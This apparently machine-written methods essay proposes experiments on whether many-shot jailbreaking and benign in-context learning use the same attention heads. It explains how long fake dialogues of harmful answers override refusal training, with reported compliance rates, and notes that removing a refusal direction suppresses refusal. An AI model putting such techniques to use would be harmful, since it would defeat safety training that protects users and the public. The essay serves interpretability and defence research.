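# How to test whether harmful and benign in-context learning use the same internal mechanisms

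## What is being compared and what each answer predicts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its output depends on the prompt and on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In-context learning is a change in the model's behaviour that comes from examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the usual example, in which the model sees a list of English words with their French translations and then translates the next English word. Each example in the prompt is called a demonstration, or shot, and usually consists of a request and a response.

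Developers want chat models to follow some requests and decline others. After training a model on ordinary text, they train it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then reward the responses they prefer (reinforcement learning). One result is that the model normally refuses when a user asks for help with a crime.

Demonstrations can undo this. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker writes a long fictitious dialogue in which an assistant answers a series of harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested this in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) on Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from the AI company Anthropic, using four categories of harmful request. With 8 demonstrations, the model gave harmful responses to at most 1.2% of the requests in any category, and with 205, to between 39% and 73%, depending on the category. The model's weights didn't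 change, so this is also in-context learning. Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), treats it as a special case of in-context learning.

In benign in-context learning, a model picks up a harmless task, format or style from its prompt. In harmful in-context learning, it picks up the habit of answering requests it was trained to refuse. Both change the model's output, but the output alone isn't enough to identify which internal parts produced it. Researchers have studied parts of the problem, but no study appears to have run the full set of relevant tests on both kinds of learning.

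### The parts inside the model

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token of the prompt as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

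where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron (a block that works on each position separately), and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head number $j$. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Whatever an early demonstration contributes to the answer at the end of the prompt has to travel through them, which is why most of the experiments concentrate on heads.

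Because this equation is a sum, a researcher can also run experiments that delete or replace one head's term, leave the other terms of that layer alone, and let the later layers compute from the altered total. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, gives evidence that later layers depend on what earlier ones wrote. It traced features that earlier layers write into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read out.

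Two types of attention head matter most here. An induction head continues a pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises its probability as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a looser version of this operation, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, accounts for most in-context learning. The paper gave strong causal evidence for small models without multilayer perceptrons, where knocking out the heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but its evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

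A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the demonstrated task. Todd and colleagues found that a vector built from ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, was enough to make the model perform simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, on prompts without demonstrations. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports little overlap between these heads and induction heads. If benign in-context learning draws on more than one type of head, two benign tasks may use different components, so a difference between a harmful task and a benign one may have nothing to do with harm.

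### One formula for both kinds of learning

The question goes back to a curve. Anil and colleagues found that the strength of many-shot jailbreaking follows a power law in the number of demonstrations:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful response} \mid n \text{ demonstrations})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful response after $n$ harmful demonstrations. The left side is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged ($\mathbb{E}$) over many test requests, and it falls as the attack gets stronger. On the right, $C$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $K$ is the floor that remains however long the prompt becomes. When $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope $-\alpha$. Each doubling of $n$ multiplies the part above the floor by $2^{-\alpha}$, or about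 0.71 when $\alpha = 0.5$.

Anil and colleagues hypothesised that the mechanisms behind the jailbreak are similar to those behind in-context learning in general. They tested this on six datasets unrelated to harm, including trivia questions, logic problems and commonsense reasoning, and found power laws there as well. The effect of model size was also consistent with the hypothesis. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer demonstrations to pick up the harmful behaviour, and Anthropic noted that larger models also tend to be better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks. Ackerman and Panickssery have since replicated the power law for harmful behaviour on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

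The match made a shared mechanism worth testing. It did not establish one, for several reasons.

The benign and harmful curves come from different models. According to an appendix of the paper, the benign measurements used the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, before refusal training, and the harmful measurements used models that had already had refusal training. The two sets of curves therefore differ in both the content of the demonstrations and the training of the model.

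Power laws are also easy to find. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted four formulas to the learning curves of seven instruction-tuned models, on tasks ranging from multiple-choice reasoning to jailbreaking. The average error, measured as the root-mean-square error divided by the mean of the data, was 0.160 for a logistic curve, 0.163 for a formula derived from Bayes' theorem, 0.164 for a power law with an added bound and 0.168 for the plain power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula assumes that the model holds prior probabilities over tasks and revises them with each demonstration, whereas the plain power law assumes nothing about how the learning works. Because such different formulas fit about equally well, the shape of a learning curve is poor evidence for whether harmful and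 benign in-context learning use one set of attention heads or two.

The most direct objection comes from a toy model in another appendix by Anil and colleagues, in which a single attention head matters. If the head attended only to demonstration $i$, it would write $v_i$ to the residual stream. With $n$ demonstrations, it writes the average of these vectors, $h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i$. As $n$ grows, this average approaches a fixed value and its variance falls as $1/n$. The rest of the model turns $h_n$ into a probability of success. Because that function is curved, noise in its input shifts the expected output by an amount roughly proportional to the variance. The expected probability of success therefore approaches its limit with an error that falls as $1/n$, which is a power law with exponent $-1$.

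The same toy model can also produce this exponent in another way. Some attention always goes to the token that marks the start of the text. If its attention score is $\delta$ below the score of each demonstration, its share of the total is $e^{-\delta}/(n+e^{-\delta})$, which also falls as $1/n$. Averaging out noise is a different process from drawing attention away from an irrelevant token, but someone who had only the two curves could not tell them apart. So although the toy model does give a reason to expect power laws in jailbreaking, as Anil and colleagues proposed, it also shows why a power law alone is not enough to infer the mechanism.

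Better evidence comes from changing the model and checking whether both kinds of learning change together. Anil and colleagues did this once, in passing, when they fine-tuned a model on harmless responses to many-shot attacks. The harmful curve moved up, so the attack started from a worse position, but its slope hardly changed. The slope on benign demonstrations fell to about zero. This difference more likely arose because the fine-tuned model already gave the benign answers without demonstrations, leaving no room for improvement, than because the two kinds of learning use different mechanisms.

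### Three hypotheses

The simplest possibility is that the same components carry out both harmful and benign in-context learning, and only the content differs. Under this one-mechanism hypothesis, an attention head that carries "translate into French" in one prompt would carry "answer the request" in another. Refusal would be a default behavior, and enough demonstrations would override it as they would any other default.

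Two theoretical accounts are consistent with this. Arora and colleagues used their Bayesian formula to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough demonstrations the fitted probability of the unsafe task still reached its maximum. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue that a prompt with $N$ harmful demonstrations shifts the model's activations roughly as a small step of fine-tuning on those $N$ examples would. Their derivation, a first-order approximation, does not depend on the examples being harmful, so it would apply equally to a list of translations. But both accounts describe the learning abstractly, without identifying the components that carry it out.

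Under the refusal-gate hypothesis, shared components process the demonstrations, and a separate refusal process determines whether the model acts on the result. Recent work on refusal makes such a process plausible. Much of it involves finding directions, which are fixed patterns across the numbers in the residual stream. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of safety across languages, summarizes the main findings. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a single direction suppresses refusal of harmful requests, and that adding it makes the model refuse benign ones. Wollschläger and colleagues then found whole families of directions with these effects. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness, extracted at the request itself, and refusal, extracted at the tokens just after it. Under some jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal remained even though the model no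 longer refused.

Other results also indicate that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for the two diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusals of benign requests lie along a different and less stable direction than refusals of harmful ones.

Finding a refusal direction does not yet show that there is a refusal gate. Some component must write to that direction in the residual stream, and if the components that do so are the same heads that carry benign tasks, all of these findings are still consistent with the one-mechanism hypothesis.

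The refusal-gate hypothesis also leaves open whether a long prompt gets past the gate because its demonstrations weaken the gate or because they change the signal that reaches it. Chen and colleagues took a fixed harmful request and projected its final-token activation onto a plane in which harmful and benign prompts separate. As the number of harmful demonstrations increased from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the activation moved progressively from the harmful side to the benign side. They saw this in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

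That result may be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' claim that the harmfulness signal can outlast refusal, though the two seem to conflict. The final token is close to where Zhao and colleagues located refusal, so the drift could reflect a loss of refusal rather than of the signal that the request is harmful. The plot also tracks only harmful demonstrations. Without an equally long prompt of benign ones, it is hard to know how much of the drift comes from harmful content and how much from the prompt's length and format.

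Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B often copied a demonstrated opening phrase even when it refused the request. This hints that the model had learned from the demonstrations and something else had blocked the answer. Google's Gemma-4-31B almost never copied the phrase into a refusal, so this separation between learning and refusal may differ between models.

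The remaining possibility, the two-mechanism hypothesis, is that largely separate components do each job. It has the least direct support. Dai and Patel cite work by Halawi and colleagues, who linked the influence of false demonstrations to heads that copy misleading context and found that this influence emerges late in the model's computation. False answers are not the same as harmful ones, so the finding shows only that special heads for bad demonstrations are plausible. A real model could also fall between the hypotheses, with some heads in common and others not, in which case the experiments have to measure how much is shared.

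### What each hypothesis predicts

Four kinds of test are relevant to whether harmful and benign in-context learning use the same mechanisms. Output tests vary the demonstrations and record what the model writes. Cross-task patching takes an activation from a run on one kind of demonstration and puts it into a run on the other. The result is often a recovery score, which is the fraction of the gap between a corrupted run and a clean run that the patch closes. Task-vector comparison extracts a vector that represents the demonstrated task from each kind of run and measures how similar the vectors are. Head ablation sets an attention head's output to zero or to an average value and measures how much this impairs each kind of learning.

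In the table, a "harmful run" is a run with harmful demonstrations, and "compliance" is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. A dagger marks cells in the same row where two hypotheses make the same prediction.

| Test | 1. One mechanism | 2. Refusal gate | 3. Two mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tests: effect of the number and order of demonstrations | Alike for both kinds of learning | Can differ between them † | Can differ between them † |
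| Patching: recovery on a harmful task at heads found on benign tasks | High † | High † | Low |
| Patching: outputs of those heads moved from a harmful run into a benign run | Compliance rises almost to the level of the harmful run | Compliance rises partway; the rest requires patching the refusal process too | Compliance hardly rises |
| Task vectors summed from heads found on benign tasks | Harmful and benign vectors about as similar as those of two benign tasks † | About as similar as those of two benign tasks † | Less similar |
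| Task vectors taken from the whole residual stream | About as similar as those of two benign tasks | Less similar, mainly along the refusal direction † | Less similar † |
| Ablating heads found on benign tasks | Both kinds of learning weaken † | Both kinds of learning weaken † | Only benign learning weakens |
| Ablating heads found on harmful tasks | Both kinds of learning weaken | Only harmful behaviour changes, if the heads belong to the refusal process † | Only harmful behaviour changes † |

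Only the patching row on compliance has a different prediction for each hypothesis, and those predictions differ only in degree. If compliance rises "partway", the cause could be a refusal gate or shared heads that the researcher left out of the patch.

A researcher learns more from running both ablations in the table than from running only one. If removing the benign-task heads damages both kinds of learning, but removing some of the heads found on the harmful task changes compliance and leaves benign learning intact, the results fit a refusal gate. Of the three hypotheses, only the two-mechanism one predicts a double dissociation, in which each removal damages only its own kind of learning.

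Vector similarity needs the most care. Even under the one-mechanism hypothesis, the vectors for "translate" and "answer the request" should point in different directions because their content differs. Low similarity between a harmful vector and a benign one is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms until the researcher knows how similar two benign vectors are in the same model. The result also depends on how the vectors are extracted. A vector taken from the whole residual stream includes the refusal process, which a vector built from selected heads can leave out, and including it can make a refusal gate look like a second mechanism.

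### What the answer means for defences

Developers would like to stop harmful in-context learning and keep the benign kind, which users rely on when they show a model what they want. Anil and colleagues warned that if the same circuits serve both, it may be hard to protect against many-shot jailbreaking without damaging in-context learning in general. A refusal gate would make this easier, because developers could strengthen the gate without changing the learning. Separate components would make it easier still, at least in principle, because developers could weaken the harmful ones directly.

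The evidence from defences so far is mixed. Anil and colleagues found that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning reduced the slope of the harmful curve, so an attack with a long enough prompt would still have worked. Ackerman and Panickssery, by contrast, flattened the slope markedly by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on attacks followed by proper responses, including attacks that used fake labels for the user and the assistant. On prompts with 48 demonstrations of an assistant insulting the user, one judge model rated 4% of responses appropriate before fine-tuning and 100% after. Performance stayed essentially the same on a benign task that the model could learn only from demonstrations, which was labelling the digits in strings of ones and zeros.

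This shows that a defence can spare at least one kind of benign learning, but it is weaker evidence that harmful and benign learning use different mechanisms. The training data included some number-sequence tasks to preserve in-context learning, so the benign ability may have survived because of those tasks rather than because it was already separate. Fine-tuning can also add a new gate on top of components that both kinds of learning share.

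Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to intervene directly on activations by adding vectors to the residual stream. Every version either had too little effect on the jailbreak or disrupted normal in-context processing too. A shared mechanism would produce that pattern, but so would a poorly chosen vector. Their vectors represented the difference between user and assistant text or the model's recognition of its own writing, and none was a refusal direction.

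## Choosing the tasks, the outcome scale and the sample size

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, so harmful demonstrations have to overcome that training before they change the model's behavior. Most benign demonstrations don't have this obstacle. A list of translations, for example, shows the model which task to do, and its training doesn't oppose that task. Dai and Patel based one of their hypotheses on this asymmetry. They reasoned that because a model answers benign requests by default, examples of it doing so might add no new information.

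Suppose a researcher compares a jailbreak with a translation task and finds attention heads that matter only for the jailbreak. Those heads may respond to harmful content, or they may be needed whenever demonstrations contradict the model's usual behaviour. This comparison can't distinguish the two explanations, because the translation demonstrations don't contradict that behaviour.

### A harmless task that also overrides a habit

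The remedy is to add a harmless task that also goes against the model's habits. Flipped labels are the best-studied example. The demonstrations label positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive", and the model must label a new review the same way. If the attention heads that the jailbreak relies on also matter for flipped labels, but not for translation, they are probably more involved in overriding habits than in harm.

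| | No habit to override | A habit to override |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless content** | Translation, antonyms | Flipped sentiment labels |
| **Harmful content** | Harmful requests to a base model | Harmful requests to a refusal-trained model |

The harmless override has to work in the model under study, and in small models it often doesn't. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) scored models against the true labels, so on a two-label task a model that fully followed flipped demonstrations would get 0% and one that guessed would get about 50%. When every label in the prompt was flipped, large models scored well below 50%, but GPT-3 models only fell to about 50%, which means that the demonstrations had weakened their tendency to give the true labels without getting them to follow the flipped ones.

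*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found much the same in models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, the size range used in most work on internal mechanisms. The models' predictions matched the inverted labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. (The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but that rate counts predictions that match both the true label and its opposite, so it would be zero for any model.) A researcher who used flipped labels as the control in such a model would be comparing a successful jailbreak with a task the model had failed to learn.

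False answers to factual questions are another option, and Halawi and colleagues' work on false demonstrations is a starting point, but such answers may be less harmless than they look. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how bad examples in a prompt can make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and included false beliefs as a non-harmful comparison. On their main model, one of Google's Gemini series, misaligned answers were 16.4 percentage points more common when the false beliefs appeared as demonstrations than when the same text appeared as documents. It is therefore worth checking whether the control demonstrations alone raise compliance with harmful requests.

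Flipped labels and jailbreaks also override habits that the model learned at different stages. A model learns what "positive" means from ordinary text, but it learns to refuse mostly in the later stages of training. A task that overrides a harmless habit from those later stages, such as answering in full, polite sentences, might be a closer match to a jailbreak.

### Comparing checkpoints of one model

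A second remedy is to hold the tasks fixed and vary the training. Developers of some open models release checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after training on preferences between responses. The base model fills the missing cell in the table, harmful content with no trained refusal. If harmful and benign learning use the same heads in the base model and different heads only after preference training, refusal is the likely cause. If they already use different heads in the base model, refusal training can't be the whole explanation.

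Each training stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so a researcher can follow the same attention head through all of them, though its function may change. Dai and Patel compared three stages of one open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, and found that benign demonstrations raised harmful compliance only at the supervised stage. They did not test the base model.

Later training changes more than refusal, however. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), base models could follow flipped labels to some extent, and instruction tuning weakened this ability. Further fine-tuning that trained models to treat labels as arbitrary symbols restored it. A drop in harmful learning between the base and chat versions might therefore reflect a general decline in the ability to override learned associations. Running the harmless override task at every checkpoint would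 show how much of the drop is specific to harm.

### What to measure

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, which is the logarithm of the odds of one against the other. Three outcome measures are common, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same intervention.

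**Log-probability of a fixed answer.** The researcher writes a response in advance and records the log-probability the model assigns to it. Anil and colleagues used this measure for their power laws. It needs no judge, involves no random sampling and detects small changes. But the probability can rise greatly without any change in behaviour. A 100-token response with an average log-probability of −2 per token has a total probability of $e^{-200}$. If demonstrations raise the average to −1.5, the total becomes $e^{-150}$, which is $e^{50}$ times higher, but the model will still almost never write that response. The gain may also come from the demonstrations' style, since a model that has learned to write numbered lists will assign a higher probability to any numbered list. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that log-probability saturates. Once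 an answer is the model's top guess, the measure hardly moves, even if the model's confidence continues to grow.

**Logit difference.** This measure compares the logits of two chosen tokens, such as a right and a wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it over plain probability for patching experiments. If $LD$ stands for the logit difference, the recovery score is

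$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Zhang and Nanda's main argument against probability is that it can miss heads that work against the correct answer. In one of their tasks, a sentence introduces John and Mary, says that John gave a book to someone, and leaves the model to supply "Mary". Earlier work had found two heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, that make the correct name less likely. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the probability of the correct name averaged only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, and one of the two heads went undetected. With a stronger corruption, the probability fell to 0.0005 and the measure missed both heads, while logit difference still detected both.

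Jailbreak experiments are especially prone to this problem. When a model refuses, the probability of a harmful answer is already close to zero, so a head that pushes further towards refusal barely changes it. A refusal gate would contain such heads, so a researcher who relied on probability could miss the gate and conclude that harmful and benign in-context learning share a single mechanism.

Logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when the favoured answer becomes more likely or when the other becomes less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model will flatten its output, lower the logit of the wrong answer and look like a partial success. In a model that refuses, the same damage would look like a move towards compliance. Recording the two logits separately helps to detect such damage.

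Choosing the tokens is also harder than in the John and Mary task, because the first token of a reply doesn't reliably show whether the model will refuse. Llama-3.1-8B can copy a demonstrated opening and still refuse. In Dai and Patel's tests, when the demonstrations began with a cheerful offer to help, 51.5% of its refusals began that way too. A logit difference between a token that typically opens a refusal and one that typically opens a compliant reply would have scored many of those refusals as compliance.

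In **judged free generation**, the model writes a full response and a person or another model classifies it. This comes closest to the behaviour that matters, but it reduces many small influences to a single yes or no. An attention head that contributes to compliance will therefore seem irrelevant if it doesn't change the classification, and solely responsible if it does.

Dai and Patel count a response as compliance whenever their classifier does not label it a refusal. This is reasonable for an intact model, but an ablated model may produce nonsense, which would also count as compliance. Liu and colleagues guard against a similar error by scoring coherence separately. They never count an incoherent response as misaligned, but they keep it in the total, so a broken model gets a low misalignment score.

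The judge also makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues had people label 320 responses without knowing which condition each came from. Their model judge caught 85.1% of the failures that people had identified and correctly passed 98.9% of the other responses. In a smaller audit that included borderline cases, it flagged 14 failures, all of them real, and missed another 20. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. This is true of a constant offset, but a constant miss rate shrinks every difference. With the error rates from the larger audit, a true 10-point difference would appear as about 8.4 points. A miss rate that changed with the ablation would be worse. If half the responses were harmful and the judge's detection rate fell from 85% to 65%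 because the ablated model wrote less fluently, measured compliance would drop by 10 points even though actual compliance had not changed.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, since each takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting logit difference most when the measures disagree. That advice suits the search for important heads, but judged responses should carry more weight in the final claim about harmful learning, because a change in logits that doesn't change what the model writes is not a jailbreak.

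### Establish the effect before looking inside

Before any internal experiment, researchers need to check that harmful demonstrations change the model's behaviour, because otherwise there is little change for a mechanism to explain. Some models barely respond. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B still had a low compliance rate with 128 demonstrations in Dai and Patel's tests, and several of the models that Liu and colleagues screened did not show the kind of effect they were studying.

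The recovery formula divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If demonstrations raise compliance from 2% to 4%, the gap is 2 points, and random variation of a single point will look like 50% recovery. A researcher could easily mistake this noise for evidence that certain heads are important, then fail to find the same heads with fresh prompts.

This rule is harder to apply to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until the harmful share of the training data reached 90%, although its internal activations had shifted steadily. With reasoning off, the answers shifted too. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this result may not carry over to in-context learning, but it is a good reason to test such a model with reasoning on and off before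 concluding that demonstrations have no effect.

### Ceiling and floor effects

Suppose an ablation lowers the log-odds of success by 1.5 on each of two tasks. The log-odds of a success rate $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 50% corresponds to 0 and 99% to about 4.6.

| Task | Before ablation | After ablation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, near its ceiling | 99% | 95.7% | 3.3 points |
| Harmful, in mid-range | 50% | 18.2% | 31.8 points |

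In percentage points, the ablation seems to reduce harmful learning almost ten times as much as benign learning. The tasks differed only in their starting rates, but a reader would naturally conclude that the heads specialise in harm. This mistake is easy to make because accuracy on simple benign tasks is often near 100%, while compliance with harmful requests often isn't. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model that complies with 2% of harmful requests has almost no room to comply less.

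Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, illustrated the general problem with a memory experiment in which recall falls over time, and falls further in one condition than in the other. The larger fall doesn't show that people forget faster in that condition, because the experiment measures the probability of a correct response, while the theory is about the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two. Under two of them, forgetting was faster in the condition with the larger fall, under the third it was equally fast in both, and under the fourth it was slower.

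Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the point with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so equal changes in speed produce unequal changes in travel time. They treat ceiling and floor effects as one case of a wider problem that can also arise in the middle of a scale.

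Results are worth reporting in log-odds. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a transformer's components add to the residual stream, so their effects on logits are roughly additive. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on where it started. But converting to log-odds doesn't fix data from near a ceiling. For the same number of outputs, the variance of an estimated log-odds is about 25 times as large at 99% as at 50%, because the estimate at 99% depends on a handful of failures. Log-odds also may not be the right scale for a judge's verdict on a long response.

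It is better to adjust the number of demonstrations or the difficulty of the test items until both tasks start at the same success rate, say 60%. If one task then ends lower than the other, it has fallen further on any order-preserving scale applied to both. Researchers should select the items using a separate batch of outputs. Otherwise some items will qualify by luck, and their scores will drift back on the next run with or without ablation.

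A crossover is even more robust. In a crossover, ablating one set of heads hurts harmful learning more than ablating a second set does, but ablating the second set hurts benign learning more. Each comparison is within a single task, so stretching either task's scale can't reverse it. A double dissociation has this form, which is a large part of its appeal.

### The interaction is the quantity to estimate

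The question is whether an intervention affects harmful learning more than benign learning. Let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be the success rates on the harmful task before and after an ablation, and $B_0$ and $B_1$ the rates on the benign task. The quantity of interest is the interaction, a difference between two differences:

$$I = (H_0 - H_1) - (B_0 - B_1)$$

In the ceiling example, $I$ is about 28 percentage points, but it is zero on the log-odds scale. Liu and colleagues define an interaction of the same form to test whether an instruction to continue the pattern matters more when harmful text appears as the assistant's own past replies than when it appears as tool output.

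Researchers often skip this step. They test each effect separately, find that one is statistically significant and the other isn't, and report that the two differ. Gelman (2005) pointed out that this conclusion doesn't follow. *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, an article on teaching statistics, uses a made-up example about two drugs. One improves the performance of mice by 25 seconds with a standard error of 10, which is significant, and the other by 10 seconds with the same standard error, which is not. The difference between them is 15 seconds with a standard error of about 14, so it could easily be chance. The error is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles that found it in about half of those with a suitable design. An ablation study would make the same error if it reported that certain heads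 matter "for harmful learning only" because the drop in benign learning missed the 5% significance threshold.

The opposite error, missing a real interaction, matters just as much because the one-mechanism hypothesis predicts an interaction near zero. A non-significant interaction does not confirm that prediction. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a study may be too small to detect a real difference. An experiment cannot show that a difference is exactly zero, but it can show that the difference is smaller than some margin.

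Lakens recommends two one-sided tests for equivalence. The researcher first chooses a margin, for example 10 percentage points either way, then tests whether the data rule out an interaction of −10 or lower and whether they rule out one of +10 or higher. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the effects are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10. An estimate of 3 points with a standard error of 3 gives an interval from about −2 to 8 and passes. The same estimate with a standard error of 6 gives an interval from about −7 to 13. That result is neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to it, so the researcher should report that the experiment was inconclusive.

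Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data, or they could pick one that fits the results. When there is no theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample could detect reliably. A better option here is to run a pilot study and base the margin on how much the effect of a given ablation on performance varies between benign tasks. If the harmful task differs from a benign one no more than benign tasks differ from each other, it makes little sense to speak of a separate harmful mechanism.

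Margins in percentage points have the same ceiling problem. With a 5-point margin, the fall from 99% to 95.7% would count as no meaningful effect, even though it is as large in log-odds as the other task's fall. It is safer to set a margin on each scale and require the result to hold on both.

A null test is also useful. Kaplan compares two independent samples from the same unmodified model, which should show no difference. If they regularly differ by 6 points, a 6-point interaction after an ablation is weak evidence of a real effect.

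### How many outputs the experiment needs

The interaction combines four estimated rates, so it is noisier than any of them. When each rate comes from $n$ independent outputs and lies near 50%, its variance is $0.25/n$, and the variance of $I$ is four times that, or $1/n$. To detect an interaction of size $\delta$ with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it if it exists), using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each of the four cells needs

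$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

outputs. For a 10-point interaction, $\delta = 0.10$ and $n$ is about 784, or 3,136 outputs in total. Detecting a simple 10-point effect of one ablation on one task takes about 392 in each of two cells, so the interaction costs four times as much. Halving the interaction to 5 points multiplies the requirement by four again. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for this kind of calculation, cites earlier work showing that many standard test sets in language research are too small for the effects that papers claim.

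Showing sameness requires slightly more outputs than showing a difference. If the true interaction is zero, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about 856 outputs per cell for a 10-point margin and about 3,430 for a 5-point margin.

All of these numbers were calculated as if outputs were independent, but outputs that share a demonstration set are correlated. One set may contain unusually persuasive examples, which raise compliance on every request that follows it. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the correlation between two outputs from the same set. With $m$ outputs per set, the required number of outputs grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For 20 outputs per set and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the requirement rises from 784 to about 1,530 outputs per cell, spread over 77 demonstration sets.

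Adding new demonstration sets is a much better way to make up the shortfall than drawing more outputs from the same sets. At that correlation, 20 outputs from one set give as much information as about 10 independent outputs, and 100 give as much as about 17. The limit is 20 independent outputs, however many are drawn from the set.

Ignoring the grouping makes results look far too certain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) computed standard errors for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages made the standard errors about three times as large as treating every question as independent. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question and handles the grouping by treating the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit. In many-shot experiments, the test requests usually repeat across demonstration sets, so outputs are grouped by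 both request and demonstration set. The analysis should resample both, as Liu and colleagues did.

Pairing reduces the number of outputs needed. A researcher can run the same prompts through the intact and the ablated model and analyse the change on each prompt, so that differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel. If scores before and after ablation correlate at 0.5, the number of outputs per cell falls from 784 to about 392, before any allowance for clustering. The reduction is smaller when most of the variance comes from random sampling, because that noise is independent in each run and does not cancel. Miller suggests using token probabilities where the task allows it, which removes sampling noise, or averaging several responses to each prompt. He advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the output. Lowering it changes the behaviour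 under study, and in one of his examples it triples the variance between questions.

Of the numbers in the plan, researchers are least likely to know the intraclass correlation in advance, and the required sample size is sensitive to it. If it were 0.20 instead of 0.05, the same design would need about 3,760 outputs per cell. A pilot with a few dozen demonstration sets gives a rough estimate of it, and can also provide the starting success rates and the variation between benign tasks that the margin depends on.

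## Building harmful and benign demonstration sets that match

A large sample doesn't correct for differences other than harm between the harmful and benign demonstrations. Much of the research on refusal has such differences. A common comparison is between AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a collection of everyday ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, took 450 prompts from each to extract a refusal direction. The two collections also differ in subject and phrasing, so a component that responds to either can look like one that handles harm.

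Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed how misleading this can be in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect malicious requests. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for AdvBench and Alpaca requests reached 99.5% accuracy on the original requests. They then had GPT-4o turn the AdvBench requests into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, for example by replacing a weapon with bread. The probe classified only 20.6% of these as benign. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests in different sentence patterns, the probe classified 96.0% as benign. Both sets of rewrites were harmless and differed only in phrasing, so the probe had mostly been detecting phrasing.

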